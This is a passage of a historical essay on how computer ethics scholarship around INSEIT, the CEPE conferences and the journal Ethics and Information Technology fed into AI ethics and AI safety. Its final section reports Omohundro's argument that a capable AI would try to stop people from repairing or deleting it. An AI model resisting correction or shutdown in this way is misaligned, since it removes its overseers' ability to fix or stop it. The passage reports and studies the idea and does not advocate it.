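# How the computer ethics of INSEIT and the CEPE conferences influenced AI ethics and AI safety

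## The society, its conference and its journal, 1985 to 2011

The International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT, pronounced "insight") is a small scholarly society for people who study the moral questions that computers raise. It formed in 2000 and 2001. It organises the conference series Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE), which began in 1997 and is now held about every two years. It has close ties with the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, first published in 1999.

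The founders mostly called their subject computer ethics, while later writers preferred information ethics or digital ethics. In *The History of Digital Ethics*, Müller says this is partly because "computer ethics" made sense when computers were large visible boxes, but sounds dated now that all sorts of devices have computing inside them.

Artificial intelligence has since drawn far more attention than computer ethics ever did, and two fields have grown up around it. AI ethics is the debate, prominent since the mid-2010s, on fairness, accountability, transparency and the other social effects of AI. A typical question is whether a program that screens job applicants treats women and men alike. AI safety is research on preventing accidents, loss of control and catastrophe from capable AI systems. AI alignment, a part of AI safety, tries to make an AI system pursue what people intend or value.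 Some AI safety research concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Well before the mid-2010s, scholars around CEPE were writing about biased software, artificial agents and who is to blame for what machines do, but it is much less clear what the later fields took from them.

### Moor's argument

Walter Maner coined the name "computer ethics" in 1976 while teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, Maner noticed that cases often grew more complicated when computers were involved, and some of the resulting problems seemed wholly new. A colleague, Deborah Johnson, disagreed, arguing that computers only gave a new twist to old problems about privacy, ownership and power. Johnson's textbook, *Computer Ethics*, published in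 1985, set the research agenda for about a decade. That same year, the philosopher James Moor published an essay that became the best-known account of the field.

In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), Moor asked why computers should need an ethics of their own when most machines do not. His answer was that computers are logically malleable, meaning that people can shape them to carry out any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and connecting logical operations. He rejected cheapness and abundance as the reason, since pencils are cheap and abundant too. Computers are malleable syntactically, in the number and variety of their possible states and operations, and semantically, because those states can represent anything. They supply logic as a raw resource, as steam engines supplied power in the Industrial Revolution.

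Moor argues that because logic applies everywhere, computers will spread into nearly every activity and let people do things that nobody could do before. Often no rule covers these new actions, or the existing rules fit them badly. Moor calls this gap a policy vacuum, where "policy" includes a person's own rules of conduct as well as laws. He thinks an ethicist usually can't fill the gap just by applying a moral theory, because people are also confused about what kind of thing is at issue. Somebody has to clarify the concept before anybody can write a sensible policy.

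Moor's own example is the protection of computer programs. Others can easily copy a program once it is written, and whether copying is permissible depends partly on what kind of thing a program is. If it is like an idea or an algorithm, perhaps nobody owns it. If it is the expression of an idea, the traditional protection is copyright, and if it is a process, the traditional protection is a patent. This choice also affects what counts as copying. If a rival rewrites the whole program in different code that does the same job, someone who thinks of programs as texts will probably see a new program, while someone who thinks of them as processes may see the old one. There is also a question of value, which is why anyone should protect intellectual property at all. A burglar who steals a computer from an office raises none of these difficulties, because the rules on theft are clear and it doesn't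 matter that the stolen object is a computer.

The argument is more useful for explaining where problems come from than for solving them. Moor returned to the question of how to solve them in 1999 with a theory called just consequentialism. Under this theory, one first discards any policy that all rational, impartial people would reject as unjust, then compares the remaining policies by their consequences.

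Moor also knew that his 1985 argument relied on a forecast of a coming computer revolution, and he added another that did not. Most of what a computer does is invisible to the people who use it. This lets a dishonest programmer hide a theft, but it also hides value judgements that nobody meant as abuse. Moor's example is SABRE, an airline reservation system that American Airlines promoted and that sometimes suggested one of the airline's own flights when a better one was available. Even a programmer who wanted a neutral system would have had to decide the order in which to list flights, and every such decision reflects some value. Moor also worried about calculations too large for anyone to check. He pointed to military computers that help people decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The computer may be wrong, and there may be no time to confirm its assessment, but people deciding without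 it might do even worse.

### From a conference to a society

The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven founded the CEPE series in 1997, and Erasmus University Press in Rotterdam published the first proceedings. According to INSEIT's *History*, the plans for the journal became more definite in the summer of 1998, when van den Hoven's group met a representative of the publisher Kluwer at a conference that Moor chaired at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire.

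The journal's four founding editors were van den Hoven, Johnson, Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum. Tripathi (2000), in *14.0541 ethics & IT; children teaching IT*, forwarded their opening editorial to an academic mailing list. In it, the editors addressed the objection that nobody had ever needed a journal of washing-machine ethics. They took no position on whether information technology raises special moral problems, the question Maner and Johnson had disagreed about, and offered the journal as a place to debate it. But they insisted that no existing journal on information technology dealt explicitly with its ethical side. Their list of future topics included "the ethics of artificial intelligence", robotics, artificial life and virtual reality, with a separate entry for values embedded in the design of systems. None of the first issue's six papers had AI as its main subject. They dealt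 with virtual reality, online education, anonymity, the foundations of information ethics, common morality and Moor's just consequentialism. The issue also included a review of a Lego kit, which was its closest item to robotics.

INSEIT was founded after the conference and the journal. Van den Hoven, Johnson and a few others proposed it in December 1998 at a CEPE meeting at the London School of Economics. Everyone at CEPE 2000 could vote on the plan, and they approved it. An election followed that autumn, and the first board took office on 1 January 2001 with Johnson as president. A month later Johnson appointed Richard Spinello and Herman Tavani as co-directors. Moor and Tavani each served as president later in the decade.

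INSEIT's records conflict on where the vote took place. The history puts CEPE 2000 at Dartmouth in July, and so do INSEIT's *Bylaws of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology*, but the two accounts share the same wording, so they count as one source. INSEIT's *CEPE Conferences* puts the meeting at Boston College on 25 to 27 June. Dartmouth is more likely, because the founders had chosen it in advance. The conference list also gives Boston College for 2003, so somebody may have copied that venue into the wrong year. The disagreement over the society's age is easier to settle. INSEIT's home page gives 2000 as the year it was created, which fits the vote, while 2001 fits the first board. Tavani's announcement of the society's formation appeared in the journal in December 2000, between the vote and the first board.

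The bylaws commit the society to "normative issues" (questions about what people ought to do) concerning the design, use, distribution and effects of information technology. The statement of purpose does not single out AI. Anyone interested may join.

The Weizenbaum Award is a fair guide to whom the society admires. The board created it in 2008, according to that year's INSEIT newsletter, and named it after Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1966 Weizenbaum had published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was shocked when people confided in it. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* argued that a computer can decide by calculation, but that choosing takes human judgement. Terrell Ward Bynum, who had edited the journal issue with Moor's essay, received the first award in 2009. Later awards went to Luciano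 Floridi, the philosopher behind the theory of information ethics in the journal's first issue (2012–2013), Johnson (2015) and Moor (2017). These are mostly the people who built the field, and the rules make that likely. INSEIT's *Weizenbaum Award* requires recipients to be members of the society, so the award is weak evidence of what anyone outside it thought.

### What the field wrote about

*Bibliometric Mapping of Computer and Information Ethics* (Heersmink, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2010) mapped the topics that scholars in the field had been discussing. The journal published a revised version in 2011. The researchers collected the titles and abstracts of 1,038 articles from 2003 to 2009 in twelve journals and three sets of conference proceedings, including those of CEPE 2005 and 2007. Software identified 1,368 noun phrases that occurred at least six times. The researchers removed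 661 as uninformative, and an algorithm selected the 400 most specific of the rest. A mapping program then placed these terms on a plane, with terms that often appeared in the same title or abstract close together.

The terms fell into three clusters. One centred on privacy and included surveillance, consent, security and government. Another centred on the internet and included virtual worlds, online friendship and political participation. The third centred on the word "ethics" and included moral theory, teaching and professional conduct, as well as robots, software agents and artificial intelligence.

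AI had a small share of the study's table of frequent terms, where "artificial intelligence" has a count of 15, "moral agent" has 19, and "robot" has 34 in one column and 31 in another. These figures are rough, since the two columns differ much more on privacy, with 131 in one and 42 in the other, but even the lower number for privacy is nearly three times the one for AI. The debate on whether an artificial agent could be a moral agent, which Floridi and J. W. Sanders had started, formed a distinct group within the ethics cluster. Heersmink and colleagues took this as a sign of a separate but prominent discussion.

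The method probably understates the interest in AI somewhat. The software could not recognise synonyms, so articles on robots or artificial agents added nothing to the count for artificial intelligence. The analysis also covered only English titles and abstracts, from journals the researchers chose using their own knowledge of the field. But a better count would be unlikely to reveal a literature on AI risk, because the lists of the most frequent terms contain nothing about extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. "Safety" does appear on the map, in the privacy cluster, among terms such as informed consent and liberty.

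### What would count as influence

Much in Moor's essay is familiar from today's AI debates. In 1985 Moor worried about how far to trust calculations that no human can inspect, and AI safety researchers now have the same worry about large neural networks. This resemblance is not evidence of influence, because anyone who thinks hard about complicated machines may arrive at the worry independently.

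Bynum regards the mathematician Norbert Wiener as the founder of computer ethics because Wiener was writing about the social dangers of automatic machines in the 1940s. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maner did not know of that work when he named the field some thirty years later.

A claim of influence needs evidence that others can check. A later author may cite an argument from the CEPE tradition, meaning the scholars and arguments around the conference, the society and the journal. A person may move from that circle into AI ethics or AI safety and bring the work along. An institution, such as a research centre or a funding programme, may connect the tradition with either field, or a policy text may adopt an idea whose origin is clear from its drafters or references. A passing citation shows that an author at least knew of a paper, but it is weak evidence that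 the paper changed anything. Müller now lists existential risk from AI among the new issues of digital ethics, which shows how wide the field has become but not that the concern came from computer ethics.

Most of the arguments that later writers might have borrowed came from individual scholars, not from INSEIT, which runs conferences and gives an award. Some of these scholars published in the journal or spoke at CEPE, but they were not acting for the society when they did. Value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology, and machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that weigh moral considerations themselves, both have ties to INSEIT's circle, but the society created neither.

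A test this strict will miss some real influence. Johnson predicted in 1999 that computer ethics would disappear as a separate subject because its concerns would become part of ordinary ethics. If that has happened, even in part, some people working on AI use ideas from the CEPE tradition without knowing where they came from, and their footnotes won't show the influence.

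## From values in design to AI ethics, 1996 to 2026

### "Bias in Computer Systems"

Footnotes show the influence of at least one paper, "Bias in Computer Systems." Batya Friedman, who worked in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers), and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published it in 1996 in a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. The paper appeared before CEPE or INSEIT existed, so its only link to the CEPE tradition is Nissenbaum, who later co-founded the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*.

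Friedman and Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They sorted such bias by its source:

- Preexisting bias comes from society, or from the attitudes of the people who commission or design a system, and it can get in despite good intentions. An example in Brey (2009), in *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, is loan software that recommends against applicants with ethnic surnames.
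- Technical bias comes from the limits of hardware and software, or from technical choices. A database for matching organ donors with patients has this bias if patients on the first screen get a better chance of a match than patients on later screens.
- Emergent bias appears in use, often some time after the designers have finished. Suppose a program ranks flights for a group of domestic airlines and favours trips that stay with one airline. That may be fair among those airlines, but if international airlines join the system, the same rule puts them at a disadvantage.

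Moor had already used an airline reservation system in 1985 to show that programs contain hidden value judgements. Friedman and Nissenbaum went further with a classification that designers could use to work out where to look for them.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness still cite Friedman and Nissenbaum's paper, though some only in passing. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) mentions it in one sentence as early work, before turning to mathematical definitions of fairness from 2012 onwards and to "disparate impact", a standard from US discrimination law. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021), a survey, opens with Friedman and Nissenbaum's argument that computer systems should be judged on freedom from bias as well as on reliability, accuracy and efficiency. But the survey credits a 2016 article, "Machine Bias", with a key role in starting the wider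 discussion. The mathematics of the fairness literature and the public alarm about bias therefore came from other sources.

Other writers give Friedman and Nissenbaum's paper more credit. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, write that it "paved the way for modern-day AI ethics research". *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026), a study of how language models handle questions about attention deficit disorder, traces today's notion of systematic bias in AI to the same paper. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law article first published in 2019, finds that emergent bias describes the risks of machine learning almost perfectly, even if Friedman and Nissenbaum didn't notice this at the time.

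Criticism is better evidence of the classification's influence, because few people bother to correct a classification that nobody uses. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) calls the three categories a good starting point but too coarse for today's debate. If a system works badly for people who have had little access to technology, the bias could be preexisting, because the inequality existed before the system, or emergent, because the designers misjudged what their users could do.

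Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, go further and argue that "bias" is the wrong word for much of what language models do. Bias is a deviation from a standard. For a loan program, the law can supply that standard, and an auditor can check whether the decision changes when only the applicant's sex does. A model that helps somebody write a story makes no decision that anyone could audit in this way. Murray-Rust and colleagues would rather ask what position a model's output reflects, and how its training data, its developers and the conversation shaped that position. They credit Friedman and Nissenbaum with bringing the term "bias" into computer science, and their argument against it still starts from the pair's paper, thirty years after it appeared.

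A handful of citing works can't show how many fairness researchers know Friedman and Nissenbaum's paper, but one figure suggests that its influence on everyday practice is modest. According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, Ghosh and Wilson found that 82% of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition of bias. Some of those papers may cite Friedman and Nissenbaum, but none explicitly used their definition.

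### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, has reached language-model research more directly. She set it out in 2004 and expanded it in the 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. The theory defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the norms of its setting, rather than as secrecy or control over one's data. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. A doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. In 2025 Guangchen Lan and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft, used the theory to train language models. They had the models reason about which personal details a task called for, then rewarded them for disclosing those details and withholding the rest. Training on about 700 artificial examples reduced improper disclosures, including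 on a separate privacy test for AI assistants. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a citation in an introduction, because Nissenbaum's theory defines what the researchers trained the models to do.

### Value-sensitive design

Friedman's larger project was value-sensitive design, which developed in the 1990s. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* cites *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, a 1997 book that Friedman edited, as an early demonstration. Friedman, Kahn and Borning give the fullest early account in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. They define a value broadly, as what a person or group considers important in life, and divide the work into conceptual, empirical and technical studies.

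In a conceptual study, designers work out which values are at stake, what those values mean, and whom the system affects, including people who never use it. In an empirical study, they use interviews, surveys, experiments and observation to learn how people understand and rank the values, and whether people act as they say they do. In a technical study, they examine how a technology's features support or hinder a value, or build technology that supports it better. Designers go back and forth among these studies, and a finding in one can change another.

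The best-documented early case concerns cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2000 that 59% of the websites that collected identifying information neither told users nor asked for consent. In a poll that year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues set out to build informed consent into a web browser.

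They began with a conceptual study of consent that drew on the Belmont Report, the US guidelines for research on human subjects, and settled on five criteria. Users must get accurate information about likely harms and benefits (disclosure) and understand it (comprehension). Nobody may force or manipulate them (voluntariness), and they must be capable of consenting (competence). They also need a clear chance to refuse, at the time or later (agreement).

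In a technical study, the team then applied these criteria to five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, starting in 1995. By 1999, cookies had become more visible and users had more ways to refuse them. But both browsers still accepted every cookie by default, and neither explained what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. Internet Explorer users who wanted to refuse third-party cookies had to do so one at a time.

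The team then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. A sidebar showed each new cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise, and clicking an entry opened the controls for that cookie. While testing designs with users, the researchers found that people who face constant requests grow numb to them and start to accept or refuse by rote. Their idea of consent had not accounted for this, so they added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. The user tests had led them to correct their philosophical analysis, which a philosopher working alone might never have done.

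Friedman and colleagues call the project a proof of concept. It shows that designers can turn an ethical idea into working software. It doesn't show that browser companies will want the software, or that designers who use the method produce better systems than careful designers who don't know it.

Computer ethics was only one of several sources of value-sensitive design, and the credit is hard to divide among them. Friedman and colleagues treat it as one of four related approaches. The others are social informatics, which studies technology already in use, computer-supported cooperative work, which designs tools for people working together, and participatory design, which gives workers a say in the systems they will use. They cite Bynum, Johnson and Nissenbaum for computer ethics, and also quote Wiener and Weizenbaum. Two workshops that helped shape the method, in 1999 and 2000, drew nearly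 30 people from a similar mix of fields.

Brey, a philosopher of technology, makes much the same distinction. He classes value-sensitive design as a computer science approach to building systems, and says it uses an idea from computer ethics, the embedded-values approach. He credits Nissenbaum with first formulating that approach in 1998. It holds that a computer system can itself promote or harm a value, so ethicists should examine systems as well as the people who use them. Brey traces the inspiration for this idea to science and technology studies, where Langdon Winner had argued in 1980 that artefacts can have political consequences. He says the study of such values in computing began with the 1996 paper on bias, which Friedman co-wrote.

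The philosophers did make the idea of values in design more precise. Brey argues that a built-in consequence of an artefact need only recur in its central uses, the ones that explain why people keep making it, and not in every use. A petrol car in a museum pollutes nothing, but cars exist because people drive them, and driving them burns fuel. This answers the common objection that technology is neutral because a hammer can drive a nail, flatten dough or kill somebody, and nothing follows from all its uses. An embedded value is a built-in tendency to promote a value in an artefact's central uses. Spyware has an embedded disvalue because it harms privacy in all its typical uses. People can therefore check the claim that software "has values" by looking at how it is typically used. Brey does not claim that computers act morally or deserve blame.

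### From design for values to responsible innovation

Van den Hoven, the founder of CEPE, gave value-sensitive design a larger role than Brey, who had called it an approach within computer science. Van den Hoven's undated talk *Values, Design and Information Technology* presents it as "a way of doing ethics". The talk, subtitled "The front loading of ethics", argues that people should bring moral values into research and development from the start. In his view, information technology makes this urgent because it partly constitutes whatever people apply it to, such as health care, education and politics.

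His most distinctive argument concerns conflicts of duty. Suppose a government has a duty to protect people's security and a duty to respect their privacy, and with existing technology it can't do both. Moral philosophers usually ask which duty should give way. Van den Hoven replies that anyone with a duty to do A and a duty to do B also has a duty to bring about a situation in which they can do both. Writing O for "it is obligatory that" and ◇ for "it is possible that", the principle is:

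O(A) ∧ O(B) → O(◇(A ∧ B))

Van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel defended a version of this in 2012, building on earlier work by the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus. It applies to engineers because a new design can change what is possible. The Eastern Scheldt barrier in the Netherlands is an example. After a disastrous flood in 1953, the Dutch planned to close the estuary with a dam, which would have protected people but destroyed a tidal habitat. Engineers eventually built a barrier with gates that stay open in ordinary weather and close in a storm, so the country no longer had to choose between safety and the estuary.

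Van den Hoven argues from this that people ought to innovate if doing so today would let them meet more of their obligations tomorrow. On his account, responsible innovation produces new designs that give people more options for solving moral problems. These can be designs for institutions and concepts as well as for machines.

The argument gives people a reason to look for a better design, but there may not be one, and until somebody finds it they still have to choose. Innovation also costs money and can bring new harms, so people have to weigh the duty to innovate against their other duties. In some conflicts the two sides want incompatible things, and better software may not help, as when an employer wants to read the staff's messages and the staff object.

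The institutional evidence is strong in the Netherlands, where van den Hoven founded the Dutch Research Council's programme on responsible innovation and chaired it until 2016. He also had a role at European level, though a smaller one. He chaired an expert group that advised the European Commission on responsible innovation in 2013, and Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020, adopted "responsible research and innovation" as a theme across its funding. But the best-known European definition came in 2011 from René von Schomberg, who worked at the Commission. Under his definition, innovators and the rest of society respond to each other about whether an innovation is acceptable, sustainable and desirable. One can accept this demand for consultation without accepting van den Hoven's argument about duties.

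Van den Hoven, who founded CEPE, carried ideas about values in design into research policy, but he drew on much besides the CEPE tradition. His chapter *Ethics for the Digital Age*, whose subtitle joins value-sensitive design to responsible innovation, lists computer ethics with technology assessment, information science, science and technology studies and media studies among the fields that had examined the new technologies.

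### Whether AI ethics continues computer ethics

These routes involve a few people and papers, but a broader claim is that AI ethics as a whole is computer ethics under a new name. Stahl (2021) tested this claim most carefully in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, comparing the two literatures and using CEPE as one of the sources for deciding what counts as computer ethics.

Stahl found that most topics in computer ethics carry over to AI ethics. In his introduction to the 1985 journal issue that included Moor's essay, Bynum named the replacement of people by computers, especially in tasks that need judgement, as the central issue. Computer ethicists were already discussing privacy, computer crime and responsibility for errors too. AI ethicists still discuss nearly all of these topics, and machine learning's opacity and need for large datasets have made some of them more pressing.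 The ownership of programs, Moor's own example of a policy vacuum, gets less attention than it did. Stahl's explanation is that parts of that dispute have become settled practice, as subscription services now handle the ownership of content, and that the dispute has shifted to who may profit from personal data.

The theories changed more than the topics. Computer ethicists mostly worked with the established theories of moral philosophy, which judge actions by duties, consequences or character. AI ethics usually produces lists of principles, a format that medical ethicists had made familiar. Law and human rights also matter far more in AI ethics, while the old hope that computing would become a profession with its own binding code, like medicine, has faded. Industry, the media and governments take part in AI ethics, as do machine-learning researchers, who have their own conference on fairness,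 accountability and transparency. Computer ethics remained largely an academic subject. It had some connection to laws on data protection and intellectual property, but according to Stahl its terminology never entered public policy.

The change of theory came partly from within computer ethics. *Information Ethics in Light of Bibliometric Analyses* (Steinerová and Ondrišová, 2024) cites Floridi for five principles of AI ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four are the standard principles of medical ethics. Floridi, who belongs to the CEPE tradition, thus helped AI ethicists adopt a framework that computer ethicists had seldom used. Counting only borrowed theories would miss this link, because what connects the two fields here is a person who worked in both.

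Stahl admits that the border between the two debates is fuzzy and that one could plausibly treat AI ethics as a part or an extension of computer ethics. His comparison is also one scholar's reading of two large literatures, and similar topics don't prove that one debate grew out of the other. He identifies one traceable connection, which is that value-sensitive design underlies the various "by design" methods in both debates. But he also hopes that newcomers to AI ethics will learn how old many of their problems are and avoid reinventing the answers, which suggests that most of them were not already reading computer ethics.

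Publication counts also support this. The 2011 mapping study had started from journals its authors considered part of the field. A mapping published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2018 searched by subject instead and found 8,031 articles from 2000 to 2016, most of them outside the ethics journals. The yearly number rose from between 100 and 200 at the start to almost 1,200 in 2016, about five times the growth of scientific publishing in general. By then computer scientists were producing more of these articles than researchers in any other discipline. Terms in the articles clustered around law, medicine, business and data security, with wide gaps between the legal and the technical vocabulary.

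The same word could also mean different things in different disciplines. "Autonomy" in a medical article usually meant a patient's right to decide, while in computer science it often meant a machine's ability to act without people. Articles in the ethics journals hardly discussed the technical definitions of privacy that computer scientists were using. The researchers had chosen their search terms together with the EU's data protection supervisor, which probably tilted the results towards privacy. Their data also end just as AI ethics was taking off. Still, the pattern looks more like several disciplines taking up the same problems separately than like ideas spreading from one discipline to the others.

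Steinerová and Ondrišová analysed 469 publications from 1988 to 2023 that used the phrase "information ethics" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Machine ethics appeared as a new theme between 2013 and 2019, together with autonomous systems and moral agents. From 2020 to 2023, artificial intelligence was one of the leading themes, in a cluster that also contained "computer ethics" and "robot ethics". Floridi was the most cited author, with 528 citations, compared with 56 for Moor, 39 for Bynum and 36 for Johnson.

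This shows that scholars of information ethics took an interest in AI, but it can't show whether AI ethicists drew on their work. The search left out work on AI or computer ethics that didn't use the phrase. It also included a separate tradition from librarianship, which Steinerová and Ondrišová date to Robert Hauptman's work in 1988, so the counts for Moor and Johnson may be low partly because of which literature the search covered.

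*Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society* (2026) starts instead with publications on AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. It reports growth of over 100% in two large databases, particularly between 2023 and 2024, and ranks *AI & Society* as the most influential journal in both. That ranking is weak evidence that *Ethics and Information Technology* has less influence, because a search for work on AI and society favours a journal with that name. The growth matters more, because a literature that expands this fast must contain many newcomers, the people Stahl was hoping to reach.

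## Moral machines and the first meeting with superintelligence research, 1999 to 2014

Long before AI ethics began to grow quickly, philosophers who wrote for the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* or were associated with it debated whether a machine can do wrong and who should be responsible for the harm it causes. Some of them assumed that people could repair or delete a machine that misbehaved. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a capable machine would try to stop people from doing so.

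### Wrongdoing without a mind

Philosophers traditionally divide evil into moral evil, which people cause, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (Floridi and Sanders, 2001), published in the journal, argued that autonomous software was producing evil that fitted neither category. Their better-known paper on the subject appeared in *Minds and Machines*, which, according to Müller, began publishing work on ethics under Moor's editorship.

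In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) call something an agent if it meets three conditions. It and its surroundings can act on each other (interactivity), it can change its state without an outside stimulus (autonomy), and it can change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability). They count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil, even if it has no mind, feelings or free will.

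Whether something meets these conditions depends on which of its features an observer considers. Floridi and Sanders call this choice of features the level of abstraction. Their example is Menace, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that Donald Michie made from about 300 matchboxes. Each box stands for a position in the game and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move, takes out the beads that led to a defeat and adds more of those that led to a win. An observer can't see Menace learn in a single game but can see it improve over a whole tournament, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who looks inside the boxes finds only a fixed procedure for moving beads, and at that level Menace is not an agent.

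Floridi and Sanders then separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an evil if it is the source, and responsible only if it also deserves blame. A program can therefore do evil without deserving punishment, much as a rescue dog does good without deserving moral credit. The distinction is useful because large teams write software, often from parts that other people made, and it may be impossible to find one person at fault. People can still modify, isolate or delete the program. But "accountable" then means little more than "the source of the harm", which doesn't settle who should compensate the victim.

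### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, published in the journal, asked about the people who make and use the machine. His argument has five premises:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. If the machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is.
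3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Supervision can't always restore control, because the machine may have more information than its supervisor or react too quickly.
5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He calls this the responsibility gap and thinks that law and moral practice must find a way to deal with it.

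Much of the paper supports the claim about prediction. Engineers can read and correct the rules in an expert system, an older kind of program, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error. If it does so while in use, its designer even has to allow mistakes, because they are part of how it improves.

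Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have foreseen this particular wait.

The argument is weakest on how much foresight responsibility requires. The manufacturer knew that the lift would make some mistakes. Matthias admits that the firm might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. He also says that we can't determine responsibility from statistics about a machine's reliability. Yet a drug company can't predict which patient will react badly to a medicine either, and few people would say this frees it from all responsibility.

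### Johnson's reply

Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006), also published in the journal, replied to writers such as Floridi and Sanders, but its argument applies to Matthias too. Johnson starts from a standard account of action, in which an agent has mental states, including an intention to act. Those states cause the agent to do something outwardly, and this has an effect on somebody whom the agent can help or harm. Johnson accepts that computers plausibly meet every condition except the first. She argues that they have no mental states, and that even if people described them as having some, they would still lack an intention that comes from freedom.

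This does not make computers morally neutral, because designers build them to respond to inputs in particular ways and users put them to work for their own purposes. Johnson therefore wants moral criticism to cover designer, machine and user together. If a child steps on a landmine years after a war, the mine explodes without anybody's help, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. But the mine is there, and explodes as it does, because of what those people intended.

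Johnson thinks the same is true of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do. Matthias would see a responsibility gap here, but Johnson thinks that because the designer and user don't know, they are taking a risk with other people's safety and should be careful about what they release.

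Her claim that computers can never be moral agents is stronger than her reasons support. She says that nobody can know whether unpredictability in a computer resembles human freedom, which is more a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents than to rule it out. Her practical worry doesn't depend on whether they can be. If people treat computers as independent agents, they may come to believe that technology develops by itself and stop examining the choices of the people who build it.

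Johnson and Miller (2008) continued the dispute in the journal with *Un-making artificial moral agents*. Also in 2008, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* used Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction to argue against them. It argued that a user may see an independent agent where the designer sees a table of instructions, and that the designer bears full responsibility if the program can't modify that table. Brey (2014) proposed calling artefacts "moral factors", a term that recognises their moral effects without treating them as agents.

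### How to build a moral machine

Other scholars, working on machine ethics, asked how engineers could build a moral machine. In *Artificial Morality*, published in the journal, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) set the goal of designing machines that act *as if* they were moral agents. Engineers could pursue this goal without settling whether the machines really were moral agents.

Allen and colleagues distinguish three approaches. In a top-down approach, engineers give the machine an ethical theory or a set of rules to apply. In a bottom-up approach, they build or train it to meet a standard of behaviour that they may not be able to state as a theory. A hybrid approach combines the two. Allen wrote in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that sophisticated hybrids were still a long way off, and asked whether a machine with only some moral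 capacities would be better than one with none.

Moor's main contribution, a classification of ethical agents, appeared in 2006 in the engineering magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, not in the journal. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restated it with examples:

- An ethical impact agent helps or harms people, whether or not anybody intended it. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
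- An implicit ethical agent has safeguards in its design, as a cash machine does when it checks the balance and pays out the right amount.
- An explicit ethical agent can recognise what matters morally in varied situations, apply general principles and resolve conflicts between them.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, like a normal adult human.

Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents. He proposed judging them by their decisions and, above all, by how well they could justify those decisions. Such a machine might distribute aid after a disaster more fairly than people did after Hurricane Katrina. He thought the most serious obstacle was that computers lacked common sense. Moor's classification is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, asks whether it can help regulators under the EU's AI Act.

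Moor also saw that a well-meant rule can go wrong. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. Moor says that, taken literally, this law could oblige a household robot to leave home to protect strangers, or to block its owner's plans because they carried some risk.

But he did not expect robots' self-interest to cause trouble. He answered the objection that robots lack the free will that moral agents need by arguing that people need it partly to overcome their selfish impulses. He said engineers could build robots that resist such impulses, and could repair any that malfunctioned.

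### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) reached a much less comfortable conclusion in *The basic AI drives*, published in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk he gave at a workshop after that conference, explains the argument using a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

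The argument relies on a result from economics. If an agent's preferences are inconsistent, it can lose resources and gain nothing. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in a circle. An agent avoids such losses if it behaves as though it were choosing the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

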